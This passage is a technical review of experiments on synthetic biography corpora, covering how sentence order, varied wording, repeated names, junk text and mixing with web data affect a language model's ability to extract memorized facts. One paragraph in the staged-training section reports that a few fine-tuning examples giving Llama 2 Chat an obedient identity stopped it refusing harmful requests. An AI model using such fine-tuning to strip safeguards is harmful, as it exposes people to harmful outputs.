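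Several orders help because they make the preceding values unreliable as clues. In a random order, any given attribute has a one in two chance of coming before the employer. The chance that it does so in all P orders is (1/2)^P. With five other attributes, the average number that always precede the employer is

5 × (1/2)^P

which is 2.5 for one order, 1.25 for two and 0.16 for five. With five orders, usually only the name comes before the employer every time. The model could still memorize five separate texts, but connecting Meta Platforms with Anya's name works for all of them.

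More orders also give each attribute more chances to stand directly after the name, which may explain part of the result but not all of it. With two random orders, a given attribute comes first at least once for 1 − (5/6)², or 31%, of the people. Yet the model extracts 53.1% of the universities and 55.0% of the majors, so it must also have connected many facts with names that never stood directly before them.

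On shuffled corpora with one random order per person, the P-probe predicts the birth month correctly 26.1% of the time before the first value in the biography and 56.8% before the fifth. Most of this rise could come from how often the birth date is the next attribute, rather than from the model gradually recognizing the person. The probe is tested only on attributes still to come, so the birth date is next in a sixth of cases at the first position and in half at the fifth. If the probe is always right in those cases, it is right in only 11% to 14% of the others, compared with 8.3% for guessing.

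With five sentence orders, and after the same correction, the probe identified about 95% of birth months and 96% of employers at the first position, but only half of the birth cities. When Allen-Zhu and Li also varied the wording across five biographies, the probe identified all six attributes almost perfectly at the first position.

### Paired sentences

The couple variant shuffles pairs of sentences but keeps the order within each pair, so the birth date still comes before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the work city. Allen-Zhu and Li sorted the probe's predictions by which of the other five attributes had already appeared, giving 2⁵ = 32 cases for each attribute.

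The probe predicted the second fact in a pair much more accurately once the first had appeared. With five versions of each biography, this dependence was weaker but didn't disappear.

In the fact table, only the employer and work city are related. On average, 333 people share each university, so the university alone can't identify a person's major, and the model must have combined it with the name or other text. The number of versions is therefore a poor guide to how well a corpus has been shuffled, because even five versions leave a usable clue if the same fact comes first in all of them.

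Shuffling sentences does not change the word order within them. In their companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model could give a person's full birth date but often failed when asked for the year alone. In the training text, the year always followed the month and day.

The program also always puts the person's name in the first sentence, whichever sentence that is. To test the effect of the name's position, Allen-Zhu and Li moved it to the second, third or last sentence. Models could then do better at naming a person from their attributes, which they could almost never do when the name came first.

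### Later tests of order

In 2025, Zucchet and colleagues trained models on biographies with sentences in fixed or random order, using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 templates per attribute. They generated new biographies from the templates for every exposure. They concluded that random order is crucial and that the model also needs some variety in wording. Every sentence in their corpus repeats the full name, so having the name close to each value was not enough.

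This seems to conflict with the 2023 results, in which a model extracted 88% of the universities after training on five reworded biographies in a fixed order, with the full name in every sentence. Training length may explain some of the difference. Zucchet and colleagues' standard run gives each person about 32 exposures, against about 540 in 2023. A fixed order may delay learning that would still happen in a longer run.

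They score the model's predictions inside biographies with unseen wording, not its answers to questions. If these test biographies keep the fixed order of the training text, the model can use the preceding values as clues. If they are shuffled, a model trained on one order has to handle an unfamiliar one. A question that gives only the person's name avoids both problems.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026), a study of restricting some of a model's abilities to users with a key, takes shuffling further. Its corpus has 400 invented people with four attributes each, and includes all 4! = 24 orders of every biography. But the test prompt gives three of a person's facts and asks for the fourth, so the model could identify the person from those facts instead of the name. Including every order is also practical only for small corpora. For the 100,000 people in bioS, all 720 orders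 would total about 5.3 billion tokens, more than the whole 2023 training run.

Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test on pretrained models in *Where is the answer?*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on templated biographies of 3,000 invented people, with nine attributes in a fixed order. They then moved the birthday sentence to different positions, keeping the other sentences in order, and fine-tuned a separate model for each position. The models answered fewer birthday questions correctly when the sentence came later. Since the sentence itself was the same, its position must have caused the drop.

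Saito and colleagues found the same pattern with the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles. Models with 13 and 70 billion parameters did better than the 7-billion-parameter model at every position, but their accuracy also fell towards the end. Accuracy fell even though the models trained on documents and questions together, a method that largely solved the extraction problem in the 2023 experiments.

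The researchers also checked whether the models relied on the preceding text. With all the earlier sentences in place, the models predicted the articles almost perfectly. Without those sentences, they predicted the moved sentence less accurately the later it had appeared in the training text.

Shuffling the sentences of the templated biographies produced the lowest accuracy of the four training methods, a result Saito and colleagues attribute to too little learning. On film articles, however, shuffling raised average accuracy from 14.9% to 24.4%. Replacing some input tokens with random ones instead raised it to 30.4%. Random replacement also makes the preceding text a less reliable clue, but it leaves the sentences in order.

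### Order in LLM-written text

Nobody has made comparisons like these on bioR. Allen-Zhu and Li note that the order of the attributes can vary, but don't report how often each order occurs.

The four biographies printed in the paper suggest that the order of sentences varies much less than in a random shuffle, though these examples may not be typical. Nicole Pratt's and Johnathan Wade's have the same order: employer, birth date, birth city, university, major, work city. If Llama chose among the 720 possible orders at random, the chance of any two of the four matching would be below 1%. The work city also comes last in all four, which would have a 1 in 1,296 chance of happening at random.

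All four also put the birth date and birth city in one sentence, and the university and major in another. In this respect bioR is closer to the couple variant than to a fully shuffled bioS. A program can't separate the paired facts by moving whole sentences. Doing so would also damage the prose, since Anya's biography contains phrases such as "the same city" and "She later moved", which depend on what came before.

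When Llama does change the order, it changes the wording too. A biography that opens with the employer may introduce Wade as an insurance agent, while one that opens with his education would probably call him a graduate. If a model extracts more facts from five Llama-written biographies than from one, the cause could be the varied order or the varied wording.

Asking an LLM to vary the order of sentences may not be enough. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend prompts that encourage sentence shuffling, but when Saito and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, the order of sentences in the film articles barely changed. Adding four rewrites of each article raised accuracy from 40.9% to 58.1% for facts in the first sentence, but only from 10.7% to 13.2% for facts in the sixth sentence or later. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but researchers would still have to check that the order had changed.

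A program could measure order in an existing corpus by recording where each attribute value first appears, using a list of alternative names such as "P&G" to recognize values. Researchers could then calculate the entropy of the orders. With six attributes, it is log₂(720), or about 9.5 bits, if all 720 possible orders are equally common, and zero if every biography uses the same order. To assess augmentation, they would also need to compare the orders in biographies of the same person. Six attributes form 15 pairs, and two random orders agree on 7.5 of them on average. If a person's biographies agree on 14 or 15 pairs, they provide new wording but hardly any new order.

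Researchers could hold the order fixed by numbering the facts in the prompt, telling the LLM to follow that sequence, and rejecting biographies that don't. A second corpus could use the same procedure with a different random sequence for each biography. Any difference in extraction between the two corpora would then come from the order and any wording changes it causes.

Separating the two completely would require the language model to write six self-contained sentences for each person, which a program could then arrange in one order or several. The comparison would then be as clean as in bioS, but the sentences could not refer back to one another as they do in ordinary prose.

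## Variety of wording and style

Shuffling a person's six sentences five times, without changing a word in them, let Allen-Zhu and Li's model answer about 70% of the questions. When they varied the wording as well, the figure rose to 96.6%. Researchers call both changes diversity, and for wording alone the term can refer to four different things:

- the number of templates in the pool from which a program picks everybody's sentences
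- the number of versions of each person's biography
- whether every sentence repeats the person's full name
- the number of document types, such as news articles and blog posts

A corpus can vary its wording across people without varying it for any one person. Basic bioS draws on about 50 templates per attribute, but the model trains on only one sentence about Anya Briar Forger's employer.

| Corpus | Templates per attribute | Versions per person or event | Full name in every sentence | Document types |
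|---|---|---|---|---|
| bioS single | about 50 | 1 | no | 1 |
| bioS multi5 | about 50 | 5 | no | 1 |
| bioS multi5+fullname | about 50 | 5 | yes | 1 |
| bioS, resampled (2024) | about 50 | new each time | no | 1 |
| bioR (2024) | none | 40 | no | 1 |
| PANORAMA | none | about 40 | no | 6 |
| FictionalQA | none | 15 | no | 5 |

Zucchet and colleagues use 25 templates per attribute, generate a new biography for each exposure and include the person's full name in every sentence, but they use only one type of document.

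### Five versions instead of one

In bioS multi5, each person has five biographies with newly drawn templates, and the facts always come in the same order. After training on this corpus, the model answered 41% of the questions, compared with 9.7% after training on one biography per person with the same number of exposures per fact.

Wording can identify a person almost as well as a name can. The model processes four sentences before it has to predict Anya's employer, and the program could have worded them in 46 × 49 × 49 × 52, or about 5.7 million, ways. With 100,000 people and one biography each, the chance that anyone else shares all four of Anya's templates is below 2%. The model can therefore learn that Meta Platforms follows this series of phrases, without using her name or any fact about her, but a question doesn't contain those phrases.

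With five versions, the model would have to connect Meta Platforms with five different series of phrases, each appearing only a fifth as often. Anya's name is the same in all five, so every exposure can strengthen the connection between her name and her employer. If the program draws new templates each time, the earlier phrases don't help predict the employer at all. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly suggest that varied wording leads the model to focus on the structure of the knowledge rather than its exact presentation.

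Extraction stops at 41% because rewording doesn't change the values. Anya's birth date, birth city and university still come before her employer in every version, and the model can use them to recognize her. The P-probe shows this. In a model trained on multi5, the probe identified a person's major 42.0% of the time just before the birth date, 60.1% just before the birth city, 76.1% just before the university and 99.5% just before the major itself. For the employer, which comes later in the text, the probe was right only 5.5% of the time just before the birth date, against 1.5% for a constant guess.

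Shuffling makes the values that precede the employer unreliable as clues to it, and rewording does the same for the preceding phrases. When both order and wording vary, the name is the only clue that comes before the employer every time.

### Repeating the full name

Replacing pronouns with the full name adds no new wording and leaves the order as it was, but it has a large effect. With one fixed biography per person, it raised extraction from 2.3% to 63.0% for universities and from 1.1% to 50.5% for employers. The table shows how often the P-probe predicted the first token of an attribute just before the first value in the biography, in percent:

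| Corpus | Birth city, pronouns | Birth city, full names | University, pronouns | University, full names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (constant guess) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| One version | 5.9 | 52.1 | 38.0 | 67.3 |
| Two versions | 70.7 | 100 | 47.8 | 99.6 |
| Five versions | 44.6 | 100 | 44.0 | 98.7 |
| Five versions, shuffled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In "She had a professional role at Meta Platforms", the nearest clues to Anya's identity are the values in the preceding sentences. If the sentence begins with "Anya Briar Forger" instead, her name is the nearest clue. Repeating the name leaves the other clues just as reliable, which may be why extraction is still far from complete in one version with full names.

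Rewording the sentences and using the full name in each one works almost as well as rewording and shuffling them, except for the work city. With five versions in a fixed order, the probe's accuracy for the employer rose from 5.5% to 98.1% when every sentence used the full name. Full names bring no further improvement when the sentences already vary in both order and wording.

In the table, two versions with pronouns did better than five for the birth city, although Allen-Zhu and Li report that more versions generally help. They don't comment on this exception, which may be due to differences between individual training runs.

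A sentence with the full name also looks more like the test questions, which always include the full name. This resemblance could explain some of the gain in question answering, but it can't be the main reason, because accuracy also rises on the P-probe, which uses no questions.

### French biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li also tried translating biographies from English into French. Extraction rose to about 40%, nearly the same as with five English versions in a fixed order. They recommend translation as a simple form of augmentation, but give the figure only in a footnote and omit the details for clarity.

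The figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether each person had one French biography or several, whether the English ones stayed in the corpus, and which language the researchers asked the questions in. If the English biographies stayed, a French one would serve as another rewording, with the facts presumably in the same order. Employers' names would mostly stay the same in translation, but "October" would become "octobre", so the model would have to learn the date in two forms.

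The result probably doesn't mean that a model can learn a fact in French and then state it in English. That is a separate question, and the title of *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) suggests that pretraining doesn't lead models to share facts between languages.

### What rewording costs in storage

In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model needs separate space for each version of a biography. They used three corpora at 1,000 exposures per fact: bioS-simple, with one fixed text per person; resampled bioS, with a new text at each exposure; and bioR, with 40 texts per person.

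The peak capacity ratio was about 2 bits per parameter for resampled bioS, bioS-simple and bioR, though slightly lower for the last two. Forty versions of a biography don't require a model 40 times as large. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the lower ratio for bioS-simple to the model wasting capacity on memorizing sentence structures, and the lower ratio for bioR to the irrelevant material that Llama added.

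Their explanation for bioS-simple is plausible, but the deficit is surprisingly small. Storing the templates and their order takes about 43 bits per fixed biography, while the name and facts take 58 bits in a population of 100,000. If a full model stored both in proportion, only 57% of its capacity would go to the name and facts, and the capacity ratio would drop from 2 to about 1.15. Since the ratio stayed close to 2, the models either memorized little of the wording or could hold more than 2 bits per parameter when wording is counted. The capacity ratio excludes the loss on the template words, which would help decide between these explanations.

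Fixed wording therefore affects storage much less than extraction, which was only 4.4% on the similar single+permute1 corpus.

### The size of the template pool

Zucchet and colleagues varied the number of training templates per attribute from 1 to 16 and found that a model needs some variety in wording as well as shuffling. They chose the best of five learning rates for each setting but used only one random seed, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance.

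These numbers seem to describe how many wordings each person has rather than the size of the pool. The program picks training sentences separately for each person from the same 25 templates. Even if James Frida Zhu has just one sentence about his employer, the corpus as a whole can still contain all 25. Zucchet and colleagues note that they didn't vary the total number of templates. They believe overall variety helps a model learn robustly, but this experiment doesn't test that.

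A larger pool of templates could help or hurt. More templates make the model less likely to depend on a particular phrase if each person has several versions, but they make people easier to identify by wording if each person has only one. With a single template per attribute, everyone's sentences would differ only in names and values, so the wording wouldn't help identify anyone. A model trained on one fixed biography per person might therefore extract slightly more with the smaller pool, though it could still use the preceding values as clues. One template per attribute is enough for storage, as the results on bioD show.

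*Facts in Stats* (2025) studies variety in an even simpler setting, with source-target pairs in place of people and attributes, and reports that low diversity can impair generalization. Such pairs are useful for studying variety in the surrounding text separately, but they lack multi-part names and series of facts about the same person.

### From sentences to documents

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) also varied the wording of whole passages in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They had a language model write long descriptions of invented people, countries and other things, using short Wikipedia passages as patterns. They inserted these descriptions into a model's pretraining data, either repeating a passage word for word or paraphrasing it, and tracked the probability the model gave to the facts.

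The probability rose slightly at each encounter and then declined until the next. It declined faster when the model had trained on exact repeats than on paraphrases. Paraphrases therefore seem to help a model retain facts. The bioS experiments don't test this, because the people in them keep reappearing until training ends.

Chang and colleagues asked the writer to begin and end every sentence with a named entity and to avoid pronouns. Their passages therefore resemble the fullname variant of bioS, in which a model trained on a single fixed text can already extract a good deal of the information. The difference between repeats and paraphrases might be larger in ordinary prose.

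Kirchenbauer and colleagues varied the document type in FictionalQA. For each of 100 invented events, GPT-4o wrote five news articles, three social media feeds, three corporate manuals, two encyclopedia entries and two blog posts, 1,500 documents in all. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on different subsets of these documents. Each batch contained 5% invented text and 95% web text. With 50% or 100% invented text, the models appeared only to memorize it verbatim.

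The main selections were:

- ten documents per event, covering all five types
- ten documents per event, with no news articles
- thirteen documents per event, with no blog posts
- all fifteen documents, but for only two-thirds of the events
- no documents, only the lists of invented details (fact sheets) from which GPT-4o wrote them, for two-thirds of the events

On multiple-choice questions, models improved most with the selections that covered every event, less with two-thirds of the events, and least with the fact sheets. The models had memorized most of the fact sheets, so their smallest gain looks like the failure on fixed biographies.

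The comparison isn't balanced, though. There were only about 66 fact sheets, and invented text always filled 5% of the batch, so each sheet appeared about 15 times as often as each document for the same events. The models may have done badly because of the repetition, the list format or both.

The first two selections are better matched, since each has ten documents per event, one in five types and the other in four. Accuracy was similar, so a fifth type seems to add little when a model already has four. This doesn't show how one type compares with several, but researchers could test that with FictionalQA by training one model on the five news articles about each event and another on one document of each type.

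They would also need better questions. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two-thirds of the events, its accuracy rose as follows:

| Questions about | Before training, % correct | After training, % correct | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training text | 31.9 | 45.3 | 13.4 |
| Events held back | 30.5 | 43.4 | 12.9 |

A difference of half a point is well within chance for groups of 1,984 and 1,052 questions. Almost all of the gain must have come from something other than facts about particular events.

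Part of the improvement came from an odd wrong option, "Western and Eastern". The researchers took incorrect options from the answers to other questions, and this one ended up in nearly a third of the lists. The untrained model often preferred it. Of the 357 questions about training events that the model newly got right, it had first answered "Western and Eastern" to 93, and the share was similar for events held back from training. Learning to reject that option requires no knowledge of the events. Kirchenbauer and colleagues have since released a new set of questions, but their experiments use the old one. They also acknowledge that they didn't examine the effect of style in depth.

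### Paraphrases of real documents

Work on real documents suggests rewording has limits. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) compares three ways of turning a document into more training text: paraphrasing it, generating question-answer pairs from it, and Active Reading, in which a model devises its own ways to study it. The paper measures variety with self-BLEU, the average overlap in word sequences between each generated text and the others from the same source.

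Paraphrases were very similar to one another, as were question-answer pairs, even when there were only a few per source. Texts from Active Reading were more varied, and in general the more effective methods produced more variety. The question-answer pairs were the most likely to contain the answers to the test questions, yet training on them worked less well than Active Reading, so how often a fact appears can't fully explain the results. But the three methods also differ in content, so the correlation doesn't show that variety caused the better results.

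*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) compares paraphrases with new kinds of document. Language models wrote 49 paraphrases of each of 36 academic, legal and medical texts, totalling 10.9 million tokens. They also wrote blog posts, Stack Exchange-style answers and textbook chapters about the same content, totalling only 1.6 million tokens. Another 2.5 million tokens of textbook chapters covered prerequisites. The paper's subtitle gives its conclusion, that models "learn better with auxiliary views" such as these.

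The instructions for the academic paraphrases required preserving section headers, equations and technical terms, so these paraphrases keep the order of the original, much like the biographies in bioS multi5. Textbook chapters and blog posts reorganize the material, and their advantage may come partly from the new order. A researcher could test this by adding paraphrases with the sections or paragraphs rearranged.

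### Whether fifty templates amount to a style

A writer's style shows throughout a text, in its tone, the facts it combines and what it leaves the reader to infer. The bioS program picks each sentence independently, so every biography is the same kind of mixture. A formal sentence about someone's faculty mentors can follow one about their annual birthday celebration. Each of the roughly 50 templates for an attribute states one fact about one person in a declarative sentence, and most differ only in the verb or the phrase around it.

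These templates vary widely in wording but share one style. None of the 11 trillion possible biographies per person in resampled bioS requires a reader to infer Anya's employer from another sentence, or gives her university and major in the same sentence.

This kind of variety is still enough to show that memorization doesn't ensure extraction, since changing only the wording and order of the sentences turned failure into near-perfect scores. In this setting, at least, a model can learn to answer questions about memorized facts without training on news articles or blog posts.

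The high scores are less informative about other kinds of question. Every employer question in the test has the same form, "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and the model was trained on that form with questions about 50,000 other people. A question and its answer are therefore not very different from another employer template. The value is also the same string in the biography, the question-answer pair and the scoring. A model could pass this test and still fail to connect "P&G" with Procter & Gamble, or to infer where someone works from a sentence about their move to Cincinnati. A stricter test would ask each question in several forms that the model wasn't trained on, and it would work with the existing templates.

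The number of versions needed is even harder to apply to ordinary text. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* cites Allen-Zhu and Li as finding that five versions are enough, but it uses 200 to 300 documents per invented entity in each language to better resemble natural text. GPT-5.5-mini wrote these documents in forms such as forum replies, advertisements and news items, and some of them only imply the fact.

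These documents average about 20 tokens and each presents a single fact. No birth date or university precedes the employer, so a model can't use other facts as clues, as it does with a fixed biography. If a model extracts facts well from such a corpus, the reason could be the many styles or that each fact stands alone. Splitting each bioS biography into six one-sentence documents, all with the person's full name, would show how much of the benefit comes without any change of style.

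## Training on biographies alone or with other text

In the basic experiments on bioS and bioR, the model starts from random parameters and trains only on biographies before it is given any questions. It has to learn from those biographies that "was born in" and "originated from" introduce the same kind of fact. A model that has already trained on web text starts with a large advantage, whether it then trains on bioS or bioR.

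Pretraining also gives a model practice in looking up facts by name. Zucchet and colleagues found that a model learns little about individuals until it attends to their names, and a pretrained model may already do that before it is trained on invented biographies. If so, it might connect Anya Briar Forger with her employer after training on a single fixed biography, and the failure to extract facts would apply only to models trained on nothing but biographies.

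A pretrained model can also answer some questions from prior knowledge. It may know that Meta has its headquarters in Menlo Park, so it can infer Anya's work city from her employer without having learned it from her biography. *Where Knowledge Collides* reduces this problem by using made-up names for employers and universities. A model that trains on web pages and biographies together also has to fit both into the same parameters.

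### Adding Wikipedia and books

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether ordinary English text would help a model extract facts from bioR. They replaced half of the training text with 16 gigabytes of Wikipedia articles and books. The model's English improved, but the model still struggled to answer questions about people with one biography each.

Biographies of other people helped far more. The researchers added five Llama-written biographies for each of another 100,000 people and fine-tuned the model on questions about those people. Accuracy on the original people rose from 10.0% to 76.3%, although each still had only one biography. The gain seems to have depended on training with several biographies of the same person, which Wikipedia and books rarely provide. In a similar experiment on bioS, the extra biographies helped less when their sentences were shuffled but the original people's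 biographies kept a fixed sentence order.

The control doesn't show what a fully pretrained model would do. A bioR run of the usual length has about 7.4 billion tokens, so half of it would provide 3.7 billion tokens of ordinary English, while large models train on trillions. But results from pretrained models are mostly consistent with the control. Allen-Zhu and Li note that another group later confirmed their results on a pretrained Llama with 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues' pretrained models also answered far fewer new questions after separate training than after mixed training.

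### Junk made of biographies

In their 2024 capacity study, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how junk text affects the storage of useful facts. One-eighth of the training tokens came from bioS biographies of the people whose facts the model was meant to store. The other seven-eighths came from junk bioS biographies of 100 million other people, built from the same templates and value lists. When the useful set has 200,000 people with 100 exposures each, a person in the junk set appears only once or twice during training, too rarely for the model to learn much about them.

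The table compares the capacity ratio for the useful people with the ratio after 100 exposures and no junk, which is about 1 bit per parameter:

| Exposures to useful facts | With junk | With junk, useful text marked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 times lower | 2 times lower |
| 300 | 3 times lower | the same |
| 600 | 1.5 times lower | not reported |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times lower | not reported |

At 100 exposures, the model trained with junk stores only about 0.05 bits per parameter. The last row understates the loss from junk, because a model trained without junk stores about 2 bits per parameter at 1,000 exposures, about 2.6 times as much as the model trained with it.

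The marker is a special token at the start of every useful biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the top of a web page. Nobody tells the model what the token means, but the model can learn which facts to store because only those that follow the token recur in the training data.

Junk about only 1,000 people did no harm, even though it took up just as much of the training text. This repeated junk represents facts that appear many times on the web, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. The harm therefore comes from the large number of different junk facts, not from their share of the tokens.

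This junk is unusually hard to distinguish from useful text. The program can form 160 million full names, and the junk people use more than 60% of them. An opening such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on" has no general feature that shows whether she will appear again or is one of the 100 million junk people, who mostly won't. A Wikipedia article and a page of product serial numbers, by contrast, can be told apart by their first lines. The factor of 20 may therefore be close to a worst case, and a marker would probably help less where useful text already looks different from junk.

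### Biographies among web pages

Ordinary web text competes with biographies in another way, because it contains a great deal that a model can learn. Gu and colleagues studied this with templated biographies and FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They repeated the biographies enough times to make up a chosen share of the tokens, added randomly selected web text, and shuffled everything together. They trained the models from scratch, using the architecture of Pythia, an open family of language models.

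In the main experiment, a model with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens of text, which included biographies of 320,000 people. When biographies made up 10% of the text, each person appeared about 100 times. At shares of 10%, 15% and 20%, the model completed 0.4% of the facts correctly on a test of memorization, the same as guessing. Accuracy was 0.8% at a share of 25%, 7.3% at 30%, 27.5% at 35% and 58.1% at 45%. These figures are averages over three runs, which differed by only a few percentage points.

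A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, changed even more suddenly. Its accuracy was near zero when biographies were 30% or less of the training text and reached 80% when they were 40%.

Model size has a similar effect. Gu and colleagues held the share of biographies fixed and trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size, then quickly rose above 60%. When the share was smaller, the model had to be larger before accuracy rose. They also found that accuracy jumped as the share increased in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, although those runs were short and had only 20,000 and 10,000 people.

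A lower share normally means fewer exposures, but that can't be the whole explanation. In another comparison, Gu and colleagues trained longer at lower shares, so that every 70-million-parameter model had about 400 exposures to each person:

| Share of biographies | Total tokens | Birth dates correct, % | All facts correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 billion | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 32 billion | 17.0 | 39.7 |
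| 80% | 16 billion | 79.8 | 87.1 |

The biographies appeared equally often in total, and only the amount of web text differed. When biographies made up 20% of the training text, this model stayed near zero even after about 3,000 exposures, and the model with 410 million parameters stayed near zero after about 200.

Training longer helps at higher shares, but the time needed rises steeply as the share falls. The researchers fitted an exponential curve to the training time needed to reach 40% accuracy at shares of 30% and above. Extending the curve to 25% gives a training time 2.7 times as long as at 30%, but the actual time was more than twice that prediction.

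The model could have stored the biographies. Names and attribute values for 320,000 people come to about 18 million bits, and 70 million parameters could hold 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. But the model reduces its total loss more by using those parameters for web text.

### Why the change is so sudden

Gu and colleagues explain this as a knapsack problem, in which a model with limited space keeps whatever is worth most. They assume that the model is trained as well as its capacity allows and that the biographies and the web text have no information in common. Storing another bit of biographical fact is then worthwhile when

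r × p > (1 − r) × Aα × M^(−(α+1))

r is the share of biographies, p is how often each fact comes up within them, and M is the model's capacity. A and α describe how the loss on web text falls as capacity grows. The left side is the reduction in loss from using one more bit of capacity on biographies, and the right side is the reduction from using it on web text. The right side shrinks as M grows because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text.

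The jump is abrupt partly because every fact in the templated corpus has the same p, so if one is worth storing, they all are. In a corpus with common and rare facts, the common ones would cross the threshold first and the average would rise more gradually, though any single fact could still fall below the threshold.

To test the formula, the researchers divided 10,000 people into 100 groups with different frequencies and made their biographies 1% of the training text. They then found the lowest frequency at which models of each size reached 80% accuracy. Doubling the model's size lowered this frequency by a factor of about 2.2, fairly close to the 2.4 that the formula predicts from how the loss on web text changes with model size.

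The explanation also implies that a model could learn more if researchers threw some of the biographies away. With fewer people at the same share, each person appears more often. For the 410-million-parameter model and a share of 20%, the results were:

| People kept | Facts correct, % |
|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 0.4 |
| 800,000 | 1.2 |
| 720,000 | 39.8 |
| 640,000 | 37.5 |
| 320,000 | 23.5 |

These scores appear to count all 1.28 million people, including those whose biographies the researchers removed. With 320,000 people kept, a score of 25% would then be close to the maximum and would mean the model learned nearly all of them. Removing another 80,000 people from a corpus of 800,000 raised the score from almost zero to about 40%. Researchers who tested only one population could easily miss this effect and blame a low score on the model or the wording.

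When the share was raised to 30% instead, the same model's average on five general language tests fell by 2.1 points, and the model still hadn't learned the biographies.

### Less uniform text and pretrained models

Gu and colleagues also tested real biographies. They took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about 275,000 people and had Llama 3.1 paraphrase each one ten times. They then continued training a pretrained 410-million-parameter Pythia model on these texts, mixed with the Pile, a large general corpus. They tested whether the model could give the right month and year of birth when prompted with a person's occupation and name.

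When biographies made up 10% or 15% of the training text, the model learned the birth dates slowly. At 20%, its loss on the Pile rose so much that the researchers stopped the run early. Keeping only half the people at a share of 10% quadrupled the number of birth dates learned. So did adding short entries that contained only a name, a birth date and an occupation, in an amount equal to 10% of the original text. Raising that amount to 30% increased the number twentyfold.

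These results fit the idea that a fact has to appear often enough per token of training text for a model to learn it. Gu and colleagues didn't measure accuracy across a full range of shares and model sizes as they did for the templated corpus, so the results don't show that free prose produces the same sudden jump. The researchers expect jumps to be less visible in varied text. The people are also real, so the pretrained model may already have learned some of their birth dates.

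The threshold also appeared in a model already pretrained on English text. Researchers trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on 64 billion more tokens, 20% of them from biographies of 2.56 million invented people. Its accuracy on facts about these people was 0.4%, no better than guessing. When the researchers kept only half the people in the data, accuracy was 32.9%.

Finished models also provide some evidence for the threshold. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, and the minimum popularity needed fell with model size roughly in line with the formula. Gu and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which are only a rough guide to how often a subject appears in training text.

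### Training in stages

A model trained on new text after the biographies can stop answering questions about facts it still stores. Zheng and colleagues trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 people, then on questions about the same people, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of the last stage, accuracy on the earlier questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. This accuracy counts only the first token of each answer. Always guessing the most common first token would score about 11% on bioS, so the model did no better than this guess.

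To check whether the model still held the facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly fine-tuned it on half of the earlier questions and tested it on the other half. It answered nearly all of them completely, and still answered 96% completely at the end of the last stage. The model had trained on these questions before, so this shows that it kept the facts, not that it could extract them from the biographies alone. Keeping the lowest layers fixed during the last stage also raised accuracy on the earlier questions from 11% to 44%, without using any old data.

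They found a similar pattern in a pretrained model, though not with biographies. Llama 2 Chat refused every harmful request in a safety test. After fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity, it refused none. After fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals, it again refused about 99% of them. A low score after training on different text is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost what it learned.

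*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* divides 120,000 invented people into 100,000 for a first stage of training and 20,000 for a second. The models have the designs of Pythia and Qwen2.5, but the first stage appears to start from random parameters, to keep out the effects of earlier training. The test uses biographical sentences in wordings that the model hasn't seen for that person. The percentages are for complete values:

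| Model | Biographies per person | Training wording, % correct | New wording, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 1 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 5 | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 1 | 51.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 5 | 83.9 | 83.4 |

With one biography per person, the Pythia model got the first token of the value right 95.8% of the time with the training wording but only 15.4% with new wording. Varied wording therefore helps in newer designs too. According to the study, replay (adding a little of the old text to the new) considerably reduces forgetting in the second stage. Penalizing changes to the parameters only alters how fast the model forgets.

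### The training setting and the writer

The training setting affects how much a model stores far more than the source of the biographies does. Replacing templated biographies with Llama-written ones lowered the capacity ratio only slightly at 1,000 exposures, while adding junk text to the training data lowered it by up to a factor of 20 at 100 exposures.

The number of exposures a model needs varies just as widely. About 25 were enough for one of Zucchet and colleagues' models, which trained on biographies alone. For Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model, 3,000 weren't enough when four-fifths of its text came from the web. Neither figure applies to language models or templated text in general.

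The failure to extract facts from one fixed biography depends less on the setting. It occurred with both bioS and bioR, and it persisted when half the training text came from Wikipedia and books.

The threshold still depends on how many tokens the writer uses for each fact. BioS and bioR biographies both average about 73 tokens and contain the same six facts, so by Gu and colleagues' formula a model should start learning them at about the same share of a mix with web text. In Gu and colleagues' Wikipedia corpus, each version of a biography averages about 150 tokens, and the test covers only the birth date. If a language model wrote the biographies with no length limit and added details about career and family to each one, the facts from the table would appear less often per token. A model trained on the mix might then need a larger share of biographies to learn any of those facts.

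## What happens when both corpora get the same tests

BioS and bioR describe the same 100,000 people. Allen-Zhu and Li asked models trained on either corpus the same six questions about each person. The last column of the table shows whether the two models had the same size and number of exposures per fact.

| Test | bioS | bioR | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed training, one biography per person | 86.6% extracted | 77.7% extracted | no |
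| Separate fine-tuning, one biography per person | 9.7% (4.4% with a random order for each person) | 10.0% | no |
| The same, with 682 million parameters | near failure | near failure | yes |
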